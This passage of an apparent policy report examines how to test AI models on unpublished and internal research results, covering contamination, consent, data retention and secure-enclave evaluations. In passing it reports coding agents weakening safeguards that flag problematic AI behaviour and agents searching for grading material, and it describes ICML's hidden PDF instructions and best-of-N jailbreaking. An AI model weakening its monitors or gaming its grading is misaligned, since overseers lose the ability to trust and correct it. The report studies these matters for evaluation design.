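Epoch repeats these tasks in its normal work, so it can keep producing new versions of them. But it also drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Dropping mastered tasks lowers later scores, as First Proof's screening does. If a model averages 65% on ten tasks and Epoch removes one on which the model scores 100%, the average falls to 61%.

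Epoch's test includes some tasks that depend on judgement, but few internal results with a known outcome can supply such tasks. An experiment has a result, but it may take years to learn whether it was the right experiment to run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents produced. A test made from solved faults and finished experiments will mostly measure execution, where models are strongest, and could make them look closer to replacing researchers than they are.

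### The developer may have trained on the answers

An internal result is about as well hidden from a rival's model as a result can be, but it is less well hidden from the company's own. When engineers fix a slow training run, they discuss it in the company chat, add the fix to the shared code and perhaps write a report. The company owns all of this text and may train on it. For that company's models, the first-disclosure date is therefore the day the engineers wrote down the answer, even if the public never sees it.

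AI's growing role in the work makes this worse. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Agents must have worked on many recent problems there, so an earlier version of the model being tested may have produced the answer to a test item. Yao and colleagues faced a similar issue with recently solved mathematics problems and filtered out solutions credited to the same developer's AI.

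A developer can at least check whether each item meets the timing condition described earlier. It knows the cutoff of every stage of its own training, which outsiders have to guess, and its code history and chat logs are dated. It could then publish how many items failed. It would need to keep a copy of the dated records where its agents can't change them. EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI incident report from October that said two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

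### Why the scores can't be compared

OpenAI's 46%, Anthropic's 62.8% and Epoch's 65% measure different things. OpenAI counts whole tasks that agents finished alone, using an AI classifier to identify the successes. Epoch counts the rubric items that a piece of work satisfies, so a model could score 65% on every task without completing any. Anthropic's score comes from a different set of questions. The same model could score 20 points higher or lower on one test than on another.

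To compare models fairly, the companies would need to run each other's models on the same questions. Each company would have to show a competitor's model the code and logs from a failed training run. They are unlikely to agree to this unless an outside custodian or some technical method keeps the material hidden from the competitor.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The most thorough outside look at a company's internal evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for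 data analysis.

Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up work, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR checked records of tests that Anthropic had run and did not set any of its own.

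METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, which began in March 2024 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It called both judgements highly uncertain.

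Access to unreleased models affected this result. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could still believe that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models make that view hard to defend. METR could also date each unreleased model by when most employees got access to it, which outsiders cannot know.

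The assessment relies on an index of benchmark scores, which can be contaminated, so it is not a held-out evaluation. METR got 1.4 times, rather than 1.9, when it included models from all developers. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. New internal items with known outcomes would help check both explanations, because no developer could have tuned a model to them.

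### The redactions, and the reasons for them

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

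This reason is serious, and it applies equally to test items. A competitor who reads what went wrong in a training run learns which methods the company uses and which to avoid. Publishing such details could lose the company its lead and, if rapid progress is dangerous, make everyone less safe. OpenAI likewise says it has to balance transparency against security and the protection of proprietary information.

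But the same reason could cover merely embarrassing information, and only someone who has seen the material can tell the difference. METR had therefore secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The amount of redaction varies a good deal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

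### What outside access repairs

An outsider who reads the private evidence can check whether the public summary is fair. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as large but short of a doubling. The private version put its central estimate just below two, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

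The wording mattered because the company's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Someone who had read only the public report could not have made that correction.

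Access of this kind does less to address the other weaknesses. Anthropic could decline individual requests, METR worked from tests it had not designed, and a second team could not repeat the analysis from the published version. To test a model on internal results, an evaluator would also have to control which items are chosen. It could draw 50 recently solved problems at random from the company's records, discard any that the model might have trained on, and give the rest to a fixed version of the model. Engineers who had not worked on that model could grade the answers against the company's own solutions. The evaluator would then publish the score, the number of problems discarded and the types of problem, without revealing the problems.

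Random selection would stop staff from favouring tasks that agents do well, and the discard count would show how much of the company's work its models may already have read. This process would not make two companies' scores comparable, and it would take time. METR's assessment took more than 27 person-weeks for one company, and it did not involve writing or grading any test items.

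## What confidentiality rules and authors' consent allow

A company can decide by itself to use its internal results in a test. An academic result usually has several authors, and a university and a funder often have rights to it as well. Once the authors submit a manuscript, editors and reviewers also have a copy. Any of these people could give the result to an evaluator, but few are entitled to.

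| Who | May they lend an unpublished result? |
|---|---|
| All the authors together | Yes, unless a contract with an employer, funder or partner prevents it |
| One author alone | Not properly, because the co-authors share the credit and the risk |
| A reviewer | No |
| An editor or a conference | Only with the authors' permission |
| A funder | Not from a confidential application, though a grant contract may give it rights over finished results |
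| An employer | Often, if it owns the data or the invention, but it should still ask the authors |

Copyright protects a manuscript's wording and not its finding, so a reviewer who told an evaluator about the heat-resistant enzyme would probably not infringe copyright, but would betray the authors' confidence. Under the 2026 NeurIPS handbook, reviewers may not use ideas, code or results from a submission in their own work until that material is public and the author has given permission for that use. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, forbids reviewers to share submissions with anyone unless the programme chairs approve.

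### Rules at funders and journals

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse or critique grant applications in June 2023. Under NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited*, a reviewer who shares an application's content or "original concepts" with an online AI tool breaches confidentiality. A test question usually puts somebody's idea in new words, and because the rule covers concepts, rewording an application's ideas would not avoid a breach. NIH's reason, quoted in AERA's *NIH Prohibits Use of Generative AI in Peer Review Process* (2023), is that there is no guarantee of where data entered into these tools goes or who will use it later.

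The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is slightly less restrictive. Its *Notice to Research Community* bars reviewers from uploading any part of a proposal to an AI tool that NSF has not approved, so NSF could in principle approve one.

Journals have similar rules. In 2023, Elsevier and Springer Nature told reviewers not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools. Under the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which many journals follow, reviewers should not use what they learn from a manuscript for anyone's advantage. Publishers often revise their AI rules, so an organiser would need to check each journal's current version. Some conferences are stricter. Under the *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools* of ISCA, a computer-architecture conference, even pasting a draft review into a non-confidential AI tool counts as disclosing the paper, and the reviewer could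 be liable.

### What the machine-learning conferences allow

NeurIPS told its 2025 reviewers not to share submissions with "anyone or any LLMs" (large language models). The 2026 handbook forbids only "unsanctioned LLMs". The new wording allows an experiment in which NeurIPS randomly decides, for each paper, whether a reviewer works alone or with a language model built into the review website. The experiment includes only reviewers who have agreed to take part and papers whose authors have agreed. NeurIPS logs every exchange with the model and replaces names with random codes.

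This NeurIPS study is probably the closest precedent for testing AI models on unpublished papers with their authors' consent, although it examines how people review with AI, not whether a model can predict or reproduce a finding. The permission is also narrow, since NeurIPS bans reviewers in its evaluations and datasets track from using any language model.

ICML let authors choose between two review policies for each 2026 submission. Under the conservative policy, reviewers may not use language models at all. Under the permissive one, they may use a "privacy-compliant" model to help them understand the paper, but may not ask it to judge the paper. A model is privacy-compliant if its provider does not train on logged data and limits how long it keeps the data. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the organisers cannot realistically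 enforce this privacy requirement. A test organiser who wants to use a paper reviewed under the permissive policy should therefore assume that some AI provider already has a copy.

For 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) required people to declare any use of a language model. Under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, reviewers who let a model write or edit any part of a review must also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. Those records could help an organiser find out whether a paper's results have already reached an AI system, if the conference and the authors agreed to share them.

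### How ICML caught reviewers who broke the rule

Every reviewer whom ICML assigned to the conservative policy had said that they were willing to work without language models. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the conference checked:

1. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they picked two phrases at random and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both in the review. A person reading the PDF would not see the instruction, but a language model would.
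3. They looked for the phrases in the finished reviews, and a person checked every match.

The list allows about 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer is very unlikely to use the right pair by accident. ICML calculated a 0.0001 probability of wrongly flagging even one review.

The method flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, by 506 reviewers. For each ICML paper, the authors must nominate one of themselves as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 reviewers had this role. ICML rejected the 497 papers they represented, about 2% of submissions. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews.

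These figures imply roughly 25,000 submissions, so the flagged reviews concerned at most about 3% of them. Reviewers must have given more papers than that to chatbots against the rules. The trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and some models ignored the hidden instruction, although most followed it more than 80% of the time in trials. A reviewer who read a chatbot's summary but wrote the review in their own words would also have escaped detection.

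These results support treating the submission date as the first-disclosure date, even when reviewers have promised not to use AI. If a test organiser works from a conference's PDFs, someone has to remove the hidden instructions first, or the tested model may include two strange phrases in its answer.

### AAAI-26: confidential papers under a provider's contract

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has itself given confidential submissions to an AI model. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the model reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review at the AAAI-26 conference, in less than a day and for under $1 each. OpenAI donated the use of its model. The AI reviews were clearly labeled, gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewer.

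AAAI's code of ethics prohibits "unjustified disclosure of information". AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) says the association thinks it complied because its contracts guarantee that the provider will not store or log the papers, train on them, or use them for anything except producing the reviews. The AI system also received only the anonymous PDF, from a temporary copy.

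This is a reasonable defence of AI reviewing, because authors submit papers to have them reviewed, but it does not extend to using the papers to test models. If AAAI had removed the results sections and asked the model to predict the findings, it would have used the papers for a purpose its own contracts exclude. Biswas and colleagues instead measured the system's accuracy on public papers. They created 783 test cases by inserting errors into papers from the previous year's conference, and the system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt.

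The contract is still a useful precedent, because a conference got a leading developer to agree not to store thousands of unpublished papers. A test organiser would need the same terms from any company that supplies tools to the model. For example, AAAI's system searched the web for related work, and a search query can reveal a paper's main idea.

### ACL Rolling Review: donated papers and reviews

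The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) asks people to donate their papers and reviews for research on peer review. It collects them through ACL Rolling Review, the service that reviews papers for several of its conferences. *Yes-Yes-Yes* (Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2022) describes the original procedure. Reviewers signed a licence for their reviews, editors accepted the paper, and the authors then agreed to release the draft and its reviews. Unless all three said yes, the reviews stayed private. The authors were involved partly because a review often summarises a paper well enough for a rival to take the idea.

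The scheme uses a licence because authors could otherwise withdraw their consent, which would force researchers to change a dataset that others have already used. A test needs this protection less, because the organiser can use a spare question if an author withdraws one before the test.

According to its organisers, ARR-DC, the scheme changed in April 2024. Authors now decide whether to donate a paper when they submit it, and can change their minds during the review. They can also donate a paper that no conference accepts, which then stays confidential for two years after submission. ACL Rolling Review's *Update to ARR Data Collection License Agreements* (2026) added this delay to the licences from May 2026.

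Over five months, about half of reviewers agreed to donate their review data, according to ACL's *Review Data Collection 2022 Report Proposal*. That figure does not cover authors, whose permission matters more for a test.

As it stands, ACL's licence would not permit using donated papers to test models. Its original terms forbid commercial use, which could rule out sending a paper to a company's model, and the donors agreed to research on peer review. Accepted papers also become public straight away. But ACL waits two years to release the others, which is close to what an evaluator needs. If the authors gave one more permission, an evaluator could turn a donated paper into a question during that time. Many of these papers would become public much sooner, though, because authors usually revise a rejected paper and submit it elsewhere or post it as a preprint. Rejected papers are also more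 likely to have wrong results.

An evaluation programme could combine the two models, taking individual, revisable permission from ACL and the contract with the provider from AAAI.

### What a valid consent must cover

A single tick next to "I agree to the use of my paper for AI research" would leave most of the important questions open. The form needs to settle at least these:

- Co-authors. Every author agrees, or confirms in writing that a named author may decide for them. The form also lists any employer, funder or partner whose permission the authors need.
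- Companies. The form names each company whose model will receive the question, and any company that supplies tools to that model. Authors may accept one developer and refuse another, especially if they work with a competitor.
- Retention. It states what each company may store, for how long, who can read it, and that nobody may train on it. The dispute between the Copenhagen team and Anthropic shows how hard this is to settle afterwards.
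- Release. The organiser and the authors agree on a date for publishing the question and answer, and on what happens if the paper is delayed.
- Credit. Authors can choose between anonymity, an acknowledgement and co-authorship, which CASP offers. They also need to know who may publish a model's answer if it goes further than their own result.
- Withdrawal. Authors can withdraw freely until the organiser sends the question to a model. After that, the organiser can cancel further tests and delay the release, but can't recall what a company has already received.
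- Priority. The authors publish a hash of the result before the test.
- Patents. In Europe, an inventor who makes an invention public before filing an application can lose the right to a patent. US law allows a year's grace. A disclosure in confidence doesn't normally count as public, but it is less clear whether a chatbot's ordinary terms of service create such a confidence.
- Journal embargoes. A confidential test should not break a journal's embargo on an accepted paper, but releasing the answer early might.
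- Personal data. Dycke and colleagues point out that drafts and reviews count as personal data under EU law, because someone could identify the writers. Removing names helps but may not be enough. If the study involved patients, the authors can't consent on their behalf, so the organiser should take only summary results.

### Four authors and a pending patent

Suppose a group has finished a manuscript about the heat-resistant enzyme and has disclosed nothing publicly. An organiser wants to test models from three developers, A, B and C, on 1 March 2027. The organiser would ask each model how many degrees of tolerance the mutation adds and which second mutation improves it further.

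The university applied for a patent on 2 March 2026. The application covers the first mutation but not the second, which the group found in June. The university's patent office therefore allows the first question but refuses the second until it has filed another application.

The four authors raise different points:

- The doctoral student who did the experiments will put a thesis online on 1 June 2027 and doesn't want the answer released before then.
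- The head of the laboratory agrees, on condition that no developer stores the question.
- The third author works for an enzyme company that paid for part of the research. Its contract gives it 30 days to check anything that leaves the laboratory, so the organiser has to send the question to the company by 30 January.
- The fourth author, a statistician, has since joined developer B. She agrees to the test, but she already knows the answer, so the organiser excludes developer B's model from this question.

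The group started with two questions for three models and ended up with one question for two models. It can use the question until 1 June, when the thesis appears. Even without the thesis, the answer would normally become public in September 2027, because patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing.

Most papers will have fewer complications, but an organiser who asked only the head of the laboratory about this one would have missed the thesis, the company's contract and the statistician's new job.

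### Would researchers agree?

No survey seems to have asked researchers directly whether they would let their unpublished results be used to test AI models. The closest is one that ICML ran in November 2025 while designing its review policies. ICML asked 500 past reviewers, many of them also authors, and 74 replied. Agarwal and colleagues report that about half of the respondents, answering as authors, would require reviewers to work without language models and half would allow them. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

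Authors seem more willing to let an AI model read their unpublished papers when they get something in return. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, offered to check unpublished papers for mistakes with a tool built on Google's Gemini model. Under the terms of STOC's *Experimental Program*, nobody would log the papers, train on them or use them for anything else. Authors opted in for over 80% of the papers submitted by the time the experiment ended, according to *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025).

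Google and ICML then made the same offer before the 2026 deadline and checked about 4,500 papers, perhaps a fifth of the number ICML received. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports that 92.1% of the 869 authors who answered a survey would use the tool again. People who dislike the idea of giving their papers to an AI company presumably did not take part, so this figure is weak evidence about researchers in general.

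Reactions to AAAI's reviews, which authors did not have to request, were more mixed. About 54% of survey respondents found them useful and 20% did not. In written comments, many objected on principle that AI undermines the trust and human effort that peer review depends on.

Authors gain less from a test than from a private check of their paper, so fewer would probably agree to a test. An organiser could make the test more useful to authors by sending them the models' answers afterwards. At STOC, one author learned of a bug that had made a proof "entirely incorrect", and a model that tries to prove or predict a result might find similar problems.

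### Should conferences offer an opt-in at submission?

A conference could add a question to its submission form asking whether an evaluator may use the paper to test AI models. Even if only 1% of authors at a conference the size of ICML agreed, the evaluator would have about 250 finished, dated manuscripts to choose from. The conference already has everyone's contact details and a list of conflicts of interest. STOC, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review have shown that conference software can handle this kind of choice.

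Some of the objections are serious. Authors may worry that refusing will count against their paper, or that agreeing will. Conferences may also have a financial interest, since the companies with models to test may be sponsors, as OpenAI was at AAAI-26. These conferences cover only a few subjects, mostly within computer science, so their papers could not supply the biology or chemistry questions for which unpublished work is most valuable.

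Existing opt-ins also let one author decide for everyone. At NeurIPS, any eligible author can send a paper to Google's tool by ticking a box. Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, promise that Google will delete the paper within seven days of the programme's end and that staff will look at it only with an author's approval. One author's consent may be enough for private feedback, but test developers use a paper's result for other people's benefit and eventually publish it. Requiring every author's consent would leave fewer papers to use. If each of four authors had an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all four would agree for only 41% of papers.

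On balance, an opt-in is worth trying if the conference keeps it separate from the review. The form could ask whether authors are interested, and the evaluator could then send every co-author the full terms. Reviewers and editors should not see the answer, just as ICML hides each paper's choice of review policy from them. An independent evaluator, not the conference or its sponsors, should choose the papers and the models.

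The best time for the test would be between the submission deadline and the day reviewers receive the papers, because the ICML case shows what can happen once reviewers have them. Running the models would be quick, since AAAI's system processed almost 23,000 papers in less than a day. But getting replies from all the co-authors and writing the questions could easily take two weeks, which a conference would have to add to its schedule.

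## Keeping the questions from the company being tested

Authors can decide which companies may receive their question, but any company that runs its own model will normally see it. The weights of Claude Fable 5.2, for example, stay on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so an evaluator has to send the question there. The company could instead send its weights to the evaluator, but in *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret. Sharing weights is risky because they are expensive to produce and anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards.

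The harm from showing a company the questions depends on whether the organiser plans to reuse them. A finished model can't learn from new questions, so a developer gains little by keeping them if the organiser tests every model in the same week and then publishes everything. It gains much more if the organiser reuses them on next year's models, because the developer can train on them or ask its own scientists for the answers. A rival may also learn from the questions what a research group is working on. No safeguard helps if the developer already has the questions, as OpenAI has FrontierMath's.

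### Promises not to keep the questions

The simplest safeguard is a contract in which the company agrees not to log the questions or train on them. The contract gives the evaluator a legal claim if the company breaches it, but an outsider can rarely tell whether that has happened. Trask and colleagues add that the questions could still end up in later training data by accident.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external evaluations without the evaluators' permission. But the code deals with testing for systemic risks, so it may not cover a test of scientific ability.

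In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, published companies' answers to a survey about outside testing. One question was whether they keep the interactions of evaluators who test a model before its release. OpenAI answered that zero data retention was available on request "if technically feasible", and that this was not always so for new models. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, said it would ask evaluators whether it could keep records. A later edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, from late 2025, gives these terms:

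| Company | What it keeps from outside tests before release |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nothing, under zero data retention settings |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing, unless the evaluators agree to share it |
| xAI | Nothing |
| Z.ai | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Nothing if the evaluator asks and it is technically feasible |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No information |

Most of these entries are based on the companies' own statements. The entries also describe terms for invited evaluators, which may differ from the terms for an academic group that buys access to a released model.

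### Gaps in zero data retention

Under zero data retention, Anthropic does not store the question or the reply after returning the reply, according to its *API and data retention*. The company's computers still have to process the question, so the promise only limits how long the company has a copy.

Zero data retention protects the questions from later theft and court orders. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that, according to OpenAI, customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never stored their data.

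The promise also has exceptions, and an organiser could easily miss them. At Anthropic they include:

- Flagged text. If an automated safety system flags an exchange, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years. A question about how a virus enters human cells might well be flagged.
- Code. If the model runs calculations on Anthropic's servers, the company can keep the data for up to 30 days. Zero data retention does cover a model whose commands run on the organiser's own machine.
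- Batches. Sending many questions as one job is convenient for a large test, but Anthropic keeps the job for 29 days.
- Web search. Recent versions of the search tool run code to filter results, so they fall outside the agreement unless the organiser turns the filtering off.
- Safety labels. Anthropic keeps the results of its automated misuse checks even when it does not keep the text.

Anthropic generally doesn't block requests that use a feature an agreement excludes. An organiser with a valid agreement could therefore send 50 unpublished results through such a feature without seeing an error message.

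### Anthropic's 30-day rule and its replacement

Zero data retention is not always available for the strongest models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5 and its other most capable models, a group that now includes Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work.

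By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a log records every access. Anthropic also promises not to train on the text without the customer's express permission, but it still keeps a copy of the test questions for a month. This retention requirement led the ARC Prize Foundation not to run its verified tests on Fable 5.

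The rule would also exclude Fable 5.2 from our enzyme test, because the head of the laboratory agreed only on the condition that no developer stores the question. An organiser would need Anthropic's express authorisation, or its new arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, to include the model.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced this replacement on 1 September 2026 and offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the replacement was ready. The customer keeps the conversations in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, and Anthropic's automated systems scan the conversations there for signs of misuse. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so the organiser has to choose each one.

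The system entered public beta in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it sends the customer a report without the prompts or replies. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't review the conversations, and nobody uses them for training.

This is a clear improvement on the June rule for a test organiser. However, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that software the company wrote still has to unlock and read the text, wherever it is stored. OpenAI was preparing a similar system when that comparison appeared in September, and neither it nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design. Anthropic developed its version with more than 100 customers, including large banks, and a small academic group may not be eligible.

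### Fixing the answer in advance

An organiser can at least keep the answer from the company, because only the question has to reach the model. But a company that scores badly may suspect that the organiser changed the answer after seeing the replies. The organiser can rule this out by publishing a hash of the answer before the test (a hash commitment), just as authors can hash a finding to prove its date.

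Suppose the enzyme mutation adds 8.4 degrees of heat tolerance. The hash below is invented and shortened.

1. On 20 February 2027 the organiser writes a file with the question, the answer "8.4 degrees", the grading rule and a line of random characters.
2. A standard program called SHA-256 turns the file into a string of 64 characters that begins 5f1c09. The organiser publishes the string and keeps the file secret.
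3. On 1 March one model answers 8.1 degrees and another answers 14.
4. On 1 June the organiser releases the file. Anyone can run SHA-256 on it, get the same string and conclude that the answer was fixed before the test. If the organiser had changed 8.4 to 8.1, the string would be completely different.

Without the random characters, a rival who guessed the rest of the file's wording could find the answer in less than a second by trying all 301 possible answers from 0 to 30 degrees, to one decimal place. With 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, the rival would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations for each possible answer.

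A hash doesn't hide the question from the company or show that the answer is right. A dishonest organiser could also publish hashes of two different answers and later release the file that suits them. Publishing all the hashes in one numbered list, one per question, prevents this.

In its first round, First Proof published encrypted answers rather than a hash. Everyone then has the full text and needs only the key to read it, so the answers survive even if the organiser loses the original file. But anyone who gets the key early can read them, whereas a hash doesn't contain the text.

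METR found in August 2026 that agents under test had searched for material on how they would be graded, so the organiser should keep the answers off any system the agents can reach.

### Models that the evaluator can run

An evaluator can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending the question to anyone, so they don't need a contract. They also know exactly which version they are testing. If the model is too large for their machines and they use a hosting company, they have to trust that company with the question instead.

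This is the best protection available, but it doesn't cover the models that matter most for tracking the frontier. An organiser could still use it to try out questions before a test without exposing them. First Proof screened its problems by sending them to commercial providers, though under zero data retention. A strong open-weight model would probably catch many questions that are too easy or unclear, but not those that only the best closed models can solve.

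### How secure hardware hides both secrets

For a closed model, the evaluator and the company could both send their secrets to a third party that runs the test. *TRUCE* (2024) describes this option and an alternative that replaces the third party with a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

An enclave also has to show outsiders what software it is running, a process called attestation. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip. If the software is open source, the evaluator can build it independently and check that the hashes match.

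In a test, both sides have secrets. The company wants to hide its weights and parts of the code that runs the model, and the evaluator wants to hide the questions. The test then goes as follows:

1. One side rents the enclave. The only extra power this gives it is to switch the enclave off.
2. Each side requests the signed hash and checks the software before sending anything.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the questions.
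4. Each side uploads its secret files and code through an encrypted connection. It can black out parts of the code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they agreed on.

The list of functions is needed because the encryption only keeps outsiders from looking in. Without the list, hidden code from the company could copy the questions and send them out.

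### The Google DeepMind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had tried double-blind evaluation on its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, describes two tests in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Its program PySyft managed the uploads and approvals.

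The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent auditing group, ran the first test. It used reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, some of which were about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the replies, which its own staff judged. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second test, using private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

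A 2024 trial by OpenMined, with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, used only public material: GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset. The 2026 pilot was therefore the first to protect real secrets on both sides. But Trask and colleagues don't report the model's scores or compare them with scores from ordinary testing, so the pilot doesn't show whether secrecy changes the results.

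Speed was not a serious problem. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, though this figure comes from a 2023 article by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports a delay of less than 1% for a prototype running a 32-billion-weight model on long inputs. The legal agreements and the code review took more effort than the computing.

Scale is a bigger obstacle. The pilot used a small model on a single NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of these chips just to hold the weights. Trask and colleagues plan to connect many enclaves through encrypted links, but they have not yet tested this.

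### What the evaluators still had to trust

Isaac and colleagues state that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical report supports a weaker claim, because AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code that ran Gemini or check it all against the list of permitted functions. Some of that code was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering. Google told AVERI about this limit, and AVERI accepted it.

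Google also had several roles in the pilot. It owned the model under test, provided the cloud that ran the enclave, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the cloud provider, assuming the provider and the chip manufacturer don't conspire against them. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact builds because these include private signing keys. Running the enclave on another company's cloud, with independent verification, would remove much of the dependence on Google. Users would still have to trust Intel or AMD for the lowest layers of software on their chips, which are not public.

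Mistakes are another risk, even if everyone is honest. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the firm's security review of a Meta system that uses enclaves to process private messages. The firm found several vulnerabilities that undermined the system's privacy, and Meta fixed them. The firm also warns that any input left out of the hash can become a weakness. A similar outside review would be worth having before authors trust an enclave with unpublished results.

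Attestation also doesn't show that the uploaded weights belong to the model customers use, since the evaluator can't see them. A developer could upload several versions and publish only the best score. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the highest scorer. The organiser can prevent this by agreeing in advance how many versions the company may enter and publishing every score.

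Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave would halt if a model tampered with its own test, because the software would no longer match the hash. This seems optimistic, since the chip hashes the software as it loads and would not necessarily detect a later change.

### Which research questions suit an enclave

Questions about the result of an experiment suit this kind of testing. The enzyme question, for example, is short, the model needs no web access to answer it, and the evaluator can grade the model's numerical answer afterwards. The organiser could also keep the question and use it on later models until the thesis appears.

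Long research tasks are harder to run in an enclave. A model's web searches could reveal the question, so the enclave would need an offline library like the one in FrontierMath Erdős. To test a harness such as ProofCouncil, which calls models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all three companies would have to put their weights in linked enclaves and approve one another's code. For such systems, an organiser currently has to rely on zero data retention where it is available and use each question in only one round.

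## Whether the supply is large enough, and what a standing programme would need

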